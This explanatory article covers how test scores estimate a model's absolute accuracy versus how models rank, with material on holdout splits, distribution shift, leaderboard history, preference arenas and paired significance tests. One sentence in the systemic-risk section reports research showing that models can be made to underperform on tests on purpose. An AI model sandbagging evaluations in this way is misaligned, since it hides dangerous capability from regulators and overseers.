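# Absolute and relative performance in machine-learning evaluation: predicting how well a model will do, and ranking models

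## Two questions a test score can answer

Machine learning makes a computer program from examples instead of hand-written rules. A developer gathers cases with known answers, such as photographs of moles with their diagnoses, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program, or model, until its outputs fit those answers. To evaluate the model, the developer runs it on further cases and reports a score, such as 90% correct.

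People use a test score to answer two questions. The first is about absolute performance, which is how well a model will do on a stated population of cases, such as how often it will be right about next year's patients. The second is about relative performance, which is how models compare on the same cases, such as whether a new model is better than the one a clinic already has, and by how much. One test can answer both questions, but not equally reliably. Its scores can rank two models correctly and still be badly wrong about how often either will be right.

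### The holdout method

*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) describes the simplest form of the holdout method, the basic procedure for evaluating a model. The developer randomly splits the labelled cases into training data, often two-thirds of the total, and test data. The algorithm learns from the training data alone. The model then predicts the labels of the test cases, and its accuracy is the fraction it gets right. The split matters because a model that had only memorised its training examples would look perfect if tested on them.

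Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the score as an average over the test cases:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *f* is the model, *x<sub>i</sub>* a test case, *y<sub>i</sub>* its correct answer and *n* the number of cases. The function ℓ sets the penalty for each prediction. For plain accuracy the penalty is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the formula gives the share of wrong answers, and accuracy is one minus that share. What a user wants to know is the expected error, the average penalty over the whole population *P* from which the test cases came:

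$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X),\, Y)\big]$$

Nobody can directly calculate how well a model will do across a whole population of cases, since that would require knowing the right answer to every case, including those that do not exist yet. A test score estimates this performance, much as a poll of a thousand voters estimates an election result.

The estimate is sound if the test cases are independent of the model, are separate random draws from the population that the claim is about, and are numerous enough for chance to average out. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat these conditions as sufficient but not necessary. For instance, some kinds of dependence between the model and the test data only widen the margin of error.

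Test data can easily fail to be independent of the training data. If a dataset holds several photographs of each patient, a random split by photograph will put many patients in both the training and test sets, so the model will be tested on patients it was trained on. For that reason, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, suggest splitting by patient when the aim is to predict performance on new patients.

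A test can also lose its independence when a developer uses it to pick a winner. A simulation in the blog post *train test split* (2025) tries 24 settings of one algorithm on the same 100 test cases and keeps the best. In one run, the winner scored 93% on the test but got 91% of 10,000 fresh cases right. Over 600 repetitions, the winning score was too high by 1.5 percentage points on average. The top scorer tends to be both good and lucky on the test cases, and the luck does not carry over to new cases.

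A model with a true accuracy of 90% will score between 84% and 96% on most random tests of 100 cases. With 10,000 cases, the range narrows to about 89.4% to 90.6%.

Evaluators often don't state which population of questions an accuracy figure describes. *New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026, points out that the same figure can stand for two things. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The test is only a sample of that universe, so generalized accuracy has a larger margin of error. Two language models can therefore differ clearly on the test questions even when the evidence is too weak to conclude that they differ on the wider universe.

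### Three claims of rising strength

Suppose model A scores 85% on a test and model B scores 82%. A reader might conclude any of the following:

- A is better than B.
- A is better than B by three points.
- A will be right 85% of the time.

The true levels of two models are enough to work out the gap between them, and the gap is enough to rank them. The ranking alone is not enough to work out the gap, nor is the gap enough to work out the levels. Raschka illustrates this with three models whose accuracies are 75%, 70% and 65%. If a flawed test understates each by ten points, they score 65%, 60% and 55%. The order and the five-point gaps are right, but every level is wrong. If the flaw instead lowers the scores of weaker models more, so that the three score 65%, 56% and 47%, the gaps are wrong too, but the order is still right.

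A line of algebra shows why. Each score is the model's true accuracy plus whatever error the test introduces, so for two models

$$\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B = (\text{true}_A - \text{true}_B) + (\text{error}_A - \text{error}_B)$$

Error that affects two models' scores equally cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. A test therefore ranks the models in the wrong order only if it favours the weaker one by more than the true gap between them. But any error in a model's score makes it an inaccurate prediction of how well that model will do. Raschka therefore calls estimating absolute performance "probably one of the most challenging tasks in machine learning".

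### When the test cases are not the user's cases

Everything so far concerns the population from which the test cases came. A buyer or a hospital cares about the target population, which is the cases on which the model will actually be used. A systematic difference between the test cases and the target population is called distribution shift. *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* (Liao, Taori and Schmidt, 2022) describes question-answering models trained on Wikipedia passages that did poorly on passages from Reddit and the New York Times, although the task, finding the answer in a text, was the same.

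The distance between a score and accuracy in use therefore has two parts:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{target}} - \text{score} = (\text{acc}_{\text{test population}} - \text{score}) + (\text{acc}_{\text{target}} - \text{acc}_{\text{test population}})$$

The first bracket is sampling error, provided the test cases are independent of the model, and it shrinks as the test set grows. The second is the effect of the shift between populations, which a larger test set does not reduce. A million test cases from the wrong population give a very precise estimate of performance on that population, which may differ from performance on the intended one.

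In a made-up example, a buyer is choosing between two tools that check whether business documents are complete. The vendor tests both on clean typed pages, where tool A scores 90% and tool B scores 87%. At the buyer's office, half of the documents arrive as phone photographs, on which both tools score lower.

| | Typed pages (the test) | Phone photographs | In use, half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
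| Tool A | 90% | 66% | 78% |
| Tool B | 87% | 61% | 74% |
| A's lead | 3 points | 5 points | 4 points |

The test ranked the two models correctly, and A's lead over B grew from three points in the test to four in use. But this buyer needed at least 85% accuracy, because below that level correcting mistakes costs more than the tool saves. A scored 90% in the test but only 78% in use. On 10,000 documents a month, the buyer had budgeted for 1,000 mistakes, could have tolerated 1,500, and gets 2,200. Choosing A over B prevents 400 mistakes a month, but the right decision was to buy neither.

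The order might not have held. If B had got 71% of the photographs right, it would have finished at 79%, ahead of A, and the test would have misled the buyer about which model to choose as well. In image recognition, rankings have proved much more stable than accuracies. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes rankings that recur from one dataset to another while accuracies do not. Koyejo, in the Stanford essay *Compass and certificate*, warns against treating this as a law. Rankings can also change, for example when some developers have trained their models towards the test more than others have.

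Levels can also be predicted. According to *train test split*, a test set that closely mirrors the conditions of use can be an excellent predictor of accuracy there, at least where the shift is modest. This claim comes from a practitioner's experience, not a measured result, but it is consistent with the example. If the buyer had tested tool A on 400 randomly chosen documents from its own post, the result would have been about 78%, plus or minus four points, which is enough to rule out 85%.

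### Choices and thresholds

Which answer a person needs depends on the decision they are making. Wager (2019), in *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection*, contrasts a company considering buying a forecasting tool with a statistician choosing between two predictive rules. The company has to know how accurate the tool is, because its value to the business depends on that. The statistician only has to know which rule errs less, and Wager proves that in some settings a standard testing method reliably identifies the better rule but is almost useless for estimating how accurate either one is.

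Much of the daily work in machine learning is choosing between alternatives. A developer tries different settings of an algorithm and keeps the best, and a research group has to show that its new method beats the old one. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (2024) treats these questions as separate formal problems. It also distinguishes comparing two finished models from comparing the algorithms that produced them, since each algorithm would produce a somewhat different model if it learned from different data. The inventor of a method cares mostly about the algorithms. Neither comparison requires knowing how often the winner will be right.

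Other decisions require comparing a model with a fixed standard. Buying a tool usually does, because the buyer can always choose to buy nothing. Complying with a law can too. The European Union's AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including many medical devices. Its provision on accuracy, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and their instructions for use to declare that level. The duty is not yet in force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives starting dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Most of the technical standards meant to specify the requirements are unfinished.

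A vendor cannot meet such a requirement by showing that its product beats five competitors, because all six may be too inaccurate. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues see a mismatch between the Act, which calls for evidence about a system in its intended use, and machine-learning evaluation, which mostly compares models with one another. The Act gives no figure for "appropriate", and the right figure depends on the job. They argue that a melanoma detector that replaces a dermatologist's check-up would have to do better than dermatologists, whereas one that only supports a family doctor might be acceptable with lower performance. Someone also has to decide whether the whole margin of error must lie above the required figure or only the estimate at its centre.

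Even a correct and very high score can mislead if it averages over the wrong thing. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite a skin-cancer app with an advertised accuracy of 99.8%. If two people in a thousand have a melanoma, a program that always answers "no melanoma" is also 99.8% accurate, but it misses every melanoma. A useful threshold for such a tool would have to cover overall accuracy, the share of melanomas it finds, and the share of its alarms that are correct.

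Judging whether a model has become dangerous is also a threshold decision, but here a high score is a sign of danger. The AI Act has a separate category for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, expect benchmarks to play a fundamental part in deciding which models belong in it. A ranking is little help with that decision, because the most capable of ten models may be harmless one year, and even the least capable of ten may be dangerous in a later year. The more serious error here is a score that is too low, and Eriksson and colleagues point to research showing that developers can program a model to underperform on a test.

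Koyejo adds that the two kinds of mistake affect different people. A team that misreads a comparison during development loses some training time pursuing a gain that does not exist. When a system passes a threshold it should have failed, the harm usually falls on people who had no part in the measurement. A company can protect itself by running a pilot before it commits, but a regulator often cannot, and must either ask for evidence in advance or intervene afterward.

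Practitioners seem to trust benchmarks, the shared tests on which developers publish their scores, more for comparing models than for making substantive decisions. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in the United States, too few to say how common any view is. Interviewees across research, product development and policy were comfortable using benchmarks to compare models. The academics generally thought public benchmarks suitable for tracking research progress. Those in product and policy often found benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions, even when their own organisation had built the test for the specific task. A low score could keep a model from being deployed, but deployment required more than a high score.

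## Why research leaderboards rank models

Practitioners who trust benchmarks mostly for comparing models are using them for their original purpose. In 1959, Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs wanted to compare the methods that various laboratories had proposed for reading handwritten characters by computer. Orr and Kang (2024) recount in *AI as a Sport* that only the inventors of each method had tested it, and that the field could not agree on which was best. Highleyman and Kamentsky had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, then scanned the 1,800 characters and stored them on punch cards.

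One method, by Woody Bledsoe and a colleague, had a published accuracy of 78.4% but got only 19.6% of the new characters right. Bledsoe asked for the data and ran his own test, described in Hardt and Recht's machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). He trained his method on the characters of 40 writers and tested it on those of the other ten, which may have been the first train-test split. Its error rate was about 60%. Chao Kong Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation, used the same split and got an error rate of 41.7%. A team at the Stanford Research Institute later lowered the error rate to 31.7%.

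Each method clearly improved on the one before, but the Stanford Research Institute team called the error rates "still far too high to be practical". In informal tests, people misread 15.7% of the characters.

In 1963 Highleyman offered the data to anyone who would pay for copying and postage. He called it "an unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard", and thought a formal standard would need more careful design.

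### What DARPA wanted to measure

Shared test data became routine after a funder insisted on it. In 1969 John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive, published a letter accusing speech-recognition researchers of attracting money with glamour and deceit. He complained that they built elaborate systems and learned nothing certain from them. According to *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's 2010 obituary of a pioneer of statistical speech recognition, most American companies and academics then either retreated to very limited problems or stayed out of the field.

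Charles Wayne therefore had sceptics to persuade when he started a new speech-recognition programme in 1986 at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. He adopted a practice from Jelinek's group at IBM, which compared algorithms using fixed training and test data and an automatically calculated score. Wayne extended this practice to competing research groups, which all worked on the same task with the same data and scoring rule. NIST ran the evaluations. This arrangement became known as the common task framework.

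DARPA wanted evidence of progress that did not depend on the researchers' word. A talk abstract from the science association AAAS (2011) describes the original purpose as insurance against fraud. For that purpose, a funder needs to know whether this year's systems beat last year's and which groups are improving, but not how well any of the systems would work in an office.

The programme's tests did not have to resemble real use. One of its datasets, TIMIT, contains ten sentences from each of 630 speakers, including "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year". Most of the speakers worked for Texas Instruments, 70% were men and about 92% were white. A telephone company could not have used a TIMIT error rate to predict how often a system would misrecognise its customers' words, but DARPA could use the error rates to compare systems tested on the same recordings.

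Many researchers disliked the scheme at first, and some compared it to being back in first grade. Some officials doubted that measurement could rescue a hopeless project: "You can not turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure". Yet researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour, and some laboratories joined the evaluations without DARPA funding. Liberman says the method made the field easier to enter and gave funders proof of gradual progress, which sustained their support for decades before the technology had a major commercial use.

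### Why papers report comparisons

Academic machine-learning researchers began using shared data at about the same time. In 1987 David Aha, a PhD student at the University of California, Irvine, began sharing a collection of datasets, partly because he wanted to compare his algorithms with a rival family of methods. Other researchers quickly adopted the collection because it let them compare their results with earlier ones on the same tasks.

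Yann LeCun, one of the creators of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits released in 1998, kept an early leaderboard on his website, listing the error rates of different methods. In February 1999 they ranged from 12% for a simple linear classifier down to 0.7% for a combination of neural networks. The digits came from an older collection in which census employees had written the training examples and high-school students had written the test examples. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups before splitting the data again. This removed a systematic difference between training and test data, but the test no longer measured how well a model trained on one group's handwriting would read the other's.

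ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, did the most to establish the competitive format. Its organisers ran a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017. In 2012 a deep neural network, a model with many layers of simple computing units, won by a wide margin, and much of the field turned to such networks as a result.

Freiesleben and Zezulka list four components of such a benchmark: a prediction problem, a dataset already split into training and test parts, a scoring rule and a public leaderboard. Its creators can supply all four without deciding who will use the models or for what. The ImageNet contest's 1,000 categories include 118 breeds of dog. Researchers at the time wanted to study how to tell many similar categories apart, and nobody had to show that dogs were as common in any user's photographs. Orr and Kang cite a finding that over 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer-vision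 papers came from work in other domains.

A researcher with a new method is usually expected to show that it beats the best previous result on a recognised benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka, borrowing a phrase from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, call this the "iron rule" of machine learning. The rule is easy to apply because a reviewer can compare two numbers from the same test without knowing anything about the field where the method will be used. To judge a claim about performance in use, the reviewer would need to know the target population, how the researcher sampled it and what level of accuracy the application requires.

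A well-known benchmark also protects authors from the suspicion that they chose data to make their method look good. *Datasets*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of researchers who set a record in Chinese-to-English translation and point out that none of them speaks Chinese. This counts in their favour because it suggests they did not tailor the method to the language.

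The same chapter explains why published instructions for collecting test data would be a poor substitute for one shared test set. When researchers carefully rebuilt two image test sets using the original procedure, accuracy fell by the equivalent of about five years of progress. If every group had collected its own test data, differences between datasets could easily have hidden differences between methods.

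Once a successful paper has used a dataset, later authors have to use it too if they want to compare their results with that paper's. That makes some kinds of research safer than others. Eriksson and colleagues quote the sociologists Koch and Peterson, who argue that when prestigious publication depends on record accuracy, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods".

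### Hardt's thesis

Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, starts by asking how image recognition improved enormously while its researchers went against statisticians' advice to lock test data away and use it once. They put the data on the internet and tested on it repeatedly while they improved their models. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories. So much reuse breaks the holdout method's condition that the test cases be independent of the model.

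Hardt calls model rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks" because they largely recur on other datasets, unlike accuracy figures. *Datasets* similarly argues that nobody can call a sentence such as "the state of the art accuracy for image classification is 95%" true or false, because the figure depends so heavily on which images are in the test. A claim such as "this design classifies images better than that one" is more likely to hold on other images.

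A practitioner can use such a ranking without relying on the winner's score. Instead of trying every type of model, a company that wants to sort photographs of its products can look up which type leads on ImageNet, train one on its own photographs and measure the accuracy itself.

The thesis rests mostly on evidence from image classification, where researchers trained competing models on the same data for a single task. Even there, a ranking on one dataset may not hold on another. In the 1990s, support vector machines did about as well as neural networks on handwritten digits, and *Datasets* counts this among the reasons why interest in neural networks dwindled. Neural networks later did clearly better on ImageNet, so a researcher who had relied on the digit results would have underrated them.

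Hardt himself doubts that the stability of earlier rankings extends to language models. Developers train these models on different and often undisclosed text, so a weaker model may score higher because its training included more material resembling the test. Hardt compares such a model to a worse student who crammed for the exam. He proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it.

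Combining many tasks into one ranking creates another difficulty. It is like counting votes from people with different preferences, and every method has flaws. On popular multi-task benchmarks, adding weak models can change the order of the leading ones.

### Ratings without an absolute level

An accuracy leaderboard still shows each model's absolute performance, even if few people should rely on that figure, but some newer leaderboards don't. Developers now use language models for tasks with no single right answer, such as drafting a letter, and one way to evaluate them is to ask people which of two answers they prefer. On Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024, a user types a request, two models reply, and the user votes for one or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

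To turn the votes into a ranking, analysts usually fit the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each language model a rating, here *a* for model A and *b* for model B, and assumes that

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}$$

If *a* and *b* are equal, the formula gives each model an even chance of winning. As *a* rises further above *b*, A's chance approaches 100%. A computer then finds the ratings that make the observed votes most probable.

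The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so adding the same constant *c* to both changes nothing, because (*a* + *c*) − (*b* + *c*) = *a* − *b*. The votes therefore cannot determine where the scale starts, and someone has to choose. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) sets one model's rating to zero. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) describes shifting the ratings so that a chosen reference model has a set score. In its analysis of Compar:IA, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) sets the average rating to 1000 and stretches the scale so that a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning.

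On that scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of votes between them, whether their ratings are 1000 and 900 or 3000 and 2900. A rating of 1000 does not mean that a model's answers are good. If every model in the arena answered a medical question wrongly, users could still prefer some wrong answers to others, and the average rating would be 1000.

A model's rating can also fall while its answers stay the same. Suppose two models are rated 950 and 1050, and an analyst adds a third that is 200 points better than the stronger one. To bring the average back to 1000, the analyst has to lower both original ratings by about 83 points, although the two models' chances against each other have not changed.

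Researchers can compute such ratings even for tasks that have right answers. In *Rethinking benchmark systems for machine learning* (AIhub, 2020), Gosiewska, Woźnica and Biecek describe a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, in which the top two models were 0.00018 apart on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. They saw no way to tell whether that gap was large or small. They proposed repeatedly resampling the test data, recording which model scored higher each time and computing ratings from the wins. The gap between two ratings gives the odds that one model will beat the other. Like the arena ratings, these ratings don't show how well a model performs in absolute terms.

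Preference arenas have spread beyond general chat. *SciArena* (2025) uses Bradley-Terry ratings for questions about scientific literature, and *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) uses them for models that write in Basque. Hardt describes benchmarks that combine scores from many tasks as the standard way to evaluate recent models, so *A Unified Perturbation Framework* is too broad when it describes modern language-model leaderboards as based on pairwise preferences rather than absolute scores. Developers often present benchmark scores as comparisons too. When Google introduced its first Gemini models, it tested them on more than 50 benchmarks and announced record results on 30.

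Voters may also judge answers by qualities other than those a reader of the ranking has in mind. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, after allowing for other formatting and for which models were competing. When the researchers adjusted the ranking for formatting, one Mistral model fell from third place to 24th. Adjusting for length and vocabulary as well moved 36 models by at least ten places.

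The adjusted ranking is not necessarily more accurate than the original. A longer or better-organised answer may be more useful, and the study could not show that formatting caused the votes. Comparisons with outside benchmarks also did not show that the adjusted ranking measured capability better. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings. The votes measure which answer people preferred, and the researchers say this is not a direct measure of factual accuracy.

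### Objections to leaderboard culture

Critics have complained about competition on shared datasets for decades. Aha recalled that at a machine-learning conference in 1995, Lorenza Saitta attacked his dataset collection for letting researchers publish dull papers about small variations on existing algorithms. *Position* (2026) argues that the field should value ideas above marginal leaderboard gains. It cites evidence that the choice of test set can decide which method looks best and that random variation between training runs can be larger than a reported improvement, so either problem can make even the ranking wrong.

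A correct ranking can leave out whether the best model is worth using, as happened with the Netflix Prize. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, offered $1 million for a system that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. The contest drew 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams, and a team passed the target in 2009. Netflix never used the winning system, which combined 104 algorithms, because its engineers decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of running it. By then Netflix had also started streaming, and it cared more about what people would keep watching than about how many stars they would give a film.

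Orr and Kang argue that leaderboard contests have turned machine learning into a sport in which a higher rank counts as progress, however much labour or energy it took. Adding energy use to the leaderboard might help, but they warn that competitors could turn that into another contest. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan accept part of the criticism. They regard a leaderboard as a useful first guide to choosing a model, and expect practitioners to weigh cost, fairness and ease of interpretation for themselves.

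The Netflix Prize is also evidence in favour of ranking models. Researchers had proposed matrix factorisation, a way of inferring hidden patterns of taste from ratings, for film recommendations as early as 1998, but it was not clear that it beat the usual methods until it did so on Netflix's data, in a contest with thousands of competitors. Although the winning system was of little use to Netflix, researchers learned from the contest which technique worked better.

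Defenders make a similar case for speech recognition and machine translation. Liberman writes that both became workable in many applications through many small improvements over several decades, with no major breakthrough and contrary to what many well-informed people had expected. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that many researchers looked down on deep learning until a striking result on a benchmark they all understood began to change their minds. He thinks the change might have taken many more years without ImageNet. Kyunghyun Cho, interviewed alongside him, was less impressed, and thought researchers could evaluate models much better if they stopped "lazily" maximising their number of publications.

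Competition has also selected better methods in the natural sciences. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went partly to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for models that predict protein structures. Those models had far outperformed all earlier methods in CASP, a prediction challenge that began in 1994.

These successes make it hard to argue that leaderboards reward only tricks. But they don't show that another way of organising research would have done worse, because we can't observe how the field would have developed under one. Hardt concedes that the success of benchmarks is "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson". Koch and Peterson suspect that the tests favoured deep learning, whose scores rise reliably with more data and computing power, and that this helped push other approaches out of fashion after about 2014. If they are right, leaderboards identified the best of the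 methods that people kept working on, but made people less likely to work on the others.

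## Why a difference is easier to measure than a level

Leaderboards also have a statistical advantage because the gap between two models' scores is often more precise than either score. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the error they share, such as the effect of an unusually hard set of test cases.

Suppose models A and B both answer the same random sample of 1,000 cases. A scores 80% and B scores 77%, with this overlap:

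| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| A wrong | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Total | 770 | 230 | 1,000 |

### The margin of error of a score and of a gap

The standard error of a score is the typical distance that chance puts between it and the model's true accuracy. For an accuracy *p* on *n* cases it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which for A is 1.26 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, and intervals built this way contain the true accuracy in about 95% of repeated tests. A's interval runs from 77.5% to 82.5% and B's from 74.4% to 79.6%. (*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses Wilson intervals, a refinement that matters mainly for small tests and for accuracies near 0% or 100%.) The two intervals overlap, so a reader might conclude that the test can't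 show which model is better.

That conclusion ignores the fact that the models answered the same cases. To use that fact, give each case a difference *d*, which is 1 if only A got it right, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise. The average of *d* is the gap between the scores, (60 − 30)/1,000 = 0.03. Its variance is the average of *d*² minus the square of the average of *d*. Since *d*² is 1 on the 90 cases where the models differ and 0 on the rest,

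$$\text{Var}(d) = 0.09 - 0.03^2 = 0.0891, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0891}{1000}} = 0.0094$$

The gap is therefore 3 points, plus or minus about 1.9, which excludes zero.

The usual formula for the variance of a difference gives the same answer and shows where the precision comes from:

$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B) = 0.1600 + 0.1771 - 2(0.1240) = 0.0891$$

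The covariance measures how much the models succeed on the same cases. If their successes were unrelated, both would be right on 0.80 × 0.77 = 61.6% of cases. They are both right on 74%, and the extra 12.4 points are the covariance. If A and B had been tested on separate sets of 1,000 cases, the covariance would have been zero and the margin of error on the gap would have been 3.6 points, too wide to exclude zero. Separate sets would need about 3,800 cases per model to match the precision of 1,000 shared cases.

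McNemar's test uses the same idea to ask whether chance could explain the gap. It discards the 910 cases on which both models were right or both were wrong, because these carry no information about which is better. If the models were equally accurate, each of the remaining 90 cases would be like a coin toss, as likely to favour B as A. With *b* cases won by A and *c* won by B, the number of A's wins would follow a binomial distribution with *b* + *c* tosses and a probability of one half. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which presents a language model for Yiddish, calculates the probability directly from that distribution. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence* uses a common approximation:

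$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|60-30|-1)^2}{90} = 9.3$$

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Equally accurate models would produce a split at least as uneven as 60 to 30 in only about two of every thousand tests.

The result depends on how often the models disagree as well as on their scores. If A alone had been right on 150 cases and B alone on 120, the scores would still have been 80% and 77%, but the statistic would have been 3.1, which is not significant. Published scores alone are therefore not enough to run the test, which requires the case-by-case results.

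Even with pairing, a test can be too small to detect a small gap. In *DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark that requires AI agents to look up facts and calculate with them, Claude Opus 4.6 got 20.1% of 268 questions right, Gemini Flash 18.4% and GPT-5.2 10.6%. Claude's lead over GPT-5.2 was clearly significant, but two equally accurate models would produce a gap at least as large as the one between Claude and Gemini about 24% of the time.

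Real models' errors overlap to varying degrees. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) examined a Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs. They repeatedly split 8,400 test cases into random halves and rescored the top 50 submissions on each half. The scores rose and fell together from one split to the next, which they attribute to the best submissions failing on roughly the same photographs.

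Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Pairing does not remove this noise, because it is independent between the two models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) considers a test of 164 questions on which a model scores 50%, with a standard error of 4 points. With pairing alone, the standard error of the gap between two models is still about 4 points. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces it to between 1 and 2 points.

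The margin of error on the gap between two models depends on which two are compared, so a leaderboard generally can't print one error bar beside each model that works for every comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers publish the standard error of each gap, along with the correlation between the models' scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that even the standard errors already reported in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

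### Cross-validation and Wager's result

The example so far assumes a separate test set. When data are scarce, developers often use cross-validation instead. They divide the data into equal parts called folds, often ten. With ten folds, they train the algorithm on nine and test it on the tenth. They repeat this until every fold has been the test set once, then average the errors over all the cases.

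Wager analyses cross-validation for models that predict a number, such as the sale price of a house. The penalty is the squared error, which is the square of the difference between the predicted and actual price. Even the best possible model makes errors, because houses with identical recorded features sell for different prices. That model predicts the average price of houses with those features.

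Let *ε<sub>i</sub>* be the difference between the price of house *i* and that average, and *δ<sub>i</sub>* the difference between the average and the model's prediction. The model's error on the house is *ε<sub>i</sub>* + *δ<sub>i</sub>*. Squaring this and averaging over *n* houses splits the cross-validation estimate into three parts:

$$\text{CV} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \varepsilon_i^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \varepsilon_i\delta_i}_{\text{cross term}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \delta_i^2}_{\text{excess error}}$$

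The noise depends only on the houses, so it is the same for every model. The excess error is the part that makes one model better than another. The cross term averages to zero because the model that predicts house *i* did not train on that house and could not have learned its *ε<sub>i</sub>*.

Wager assumes that the cases are independent draws from one population, that extreme outcomes are not too common, and that the typical size of *δ* shrinks in proportion to *n*<sup>−γ</sup>, with γ between 1/4 and 1/2. Flexible methods often learn at such rates. A simple formula of the right form, such as a straight line fitted to data that really follow one, learns faster. Under these assumptions, chance moves the noise by about *n*<sup>−1/2</sup>, while the excess error is about *n*<sup>−2γ</sup> and the cross term about *n*<sup>−(1/2+γ)</sup>. For γ = 0.4, ignoring constant factors:

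| | 10,000 cases | 1,000,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chance variation in the noise | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Excess error | 0.00063 | 0.000016 |
| Cross term | 0.00025 | 0.000004 |

With 10,000 cases, chance variation in the noise is 16 times as large as the excess error, and with a million it is 63 times as large. Wager's Proposition 1 states the consequence for a single method. As *n* grows,

$$\sqrt{n}\,\big(\text{CV} - \text{Err}^*\big) \to N\big(0,\ \text{Var}(\varepsilon^2)\big)$$

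where Err\* is the expected squared error of the best possible predictions. Neither Err\* nor the variance on the right depends on the method under test. An analyst who somehow knew Err\* would do better to report it as the error of every method than to run cross-validation.

Even so, the estimate in the table is off by only about 0.01 with 10,000 cases, which may be good enough for a company deciding whether to buy a forecasting tool. But the company can learn almost nothing from it about how close the tool comes to the best possible one.

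Proposition 2 is about comparing two methods. Subtracting one estimate from the other removes the noise exactly, leaving the difference in excess error plus the cross terms, which shrink faster. If one method's excess error shrinks faster than the other's, or shrinks at the same rate but stays smaller by a constant factor, then the ratio of the estimated gap to the true gap approaches 1, and so does the probability that cross-validation picks the better method.

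Wager illustrates this with a simulation of 1,600 cases, repeated 1,000 times. It compares random forests, which average many decision trees, with boosting, which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. The forests were noticeably more accurate, but the two methods' cross-validation estimates had almost indistinguishable distributions over the 1,000 runs. Noise alone gave each estimate a standard deviation of about 0.035. When Wager subtracted one estimate from the other within each run, the difference consistently favored the forests.

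### Limits of the cross-validation result

Wager credits the result to earlier work, especially Yang (2007), *Consistency of Cross Validation for Comparing Regression Procedures*. Yang's theorem assumes that one procedure is better by a proportion that does not shrink to zero, and that there is enough test data to detect the difference. Lei (2025), *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, strengthens the theorem and gives a simple case where ordinary cross-validation fails. The outcomes are random numbers with a true average of zero. One model always predicts zero, which is the best possible prediction, and the other predicts the average of its training data. If 80% of the data go to training and 20% to testing, the worse model gets the better score about 42% of the time on a single split, no matter how large the dataset is. More data make a gap of a given size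 easier to measure, but they also shrink the gap between these two models. Picking the wrong model does little harm here, since both predict almost the same thing.

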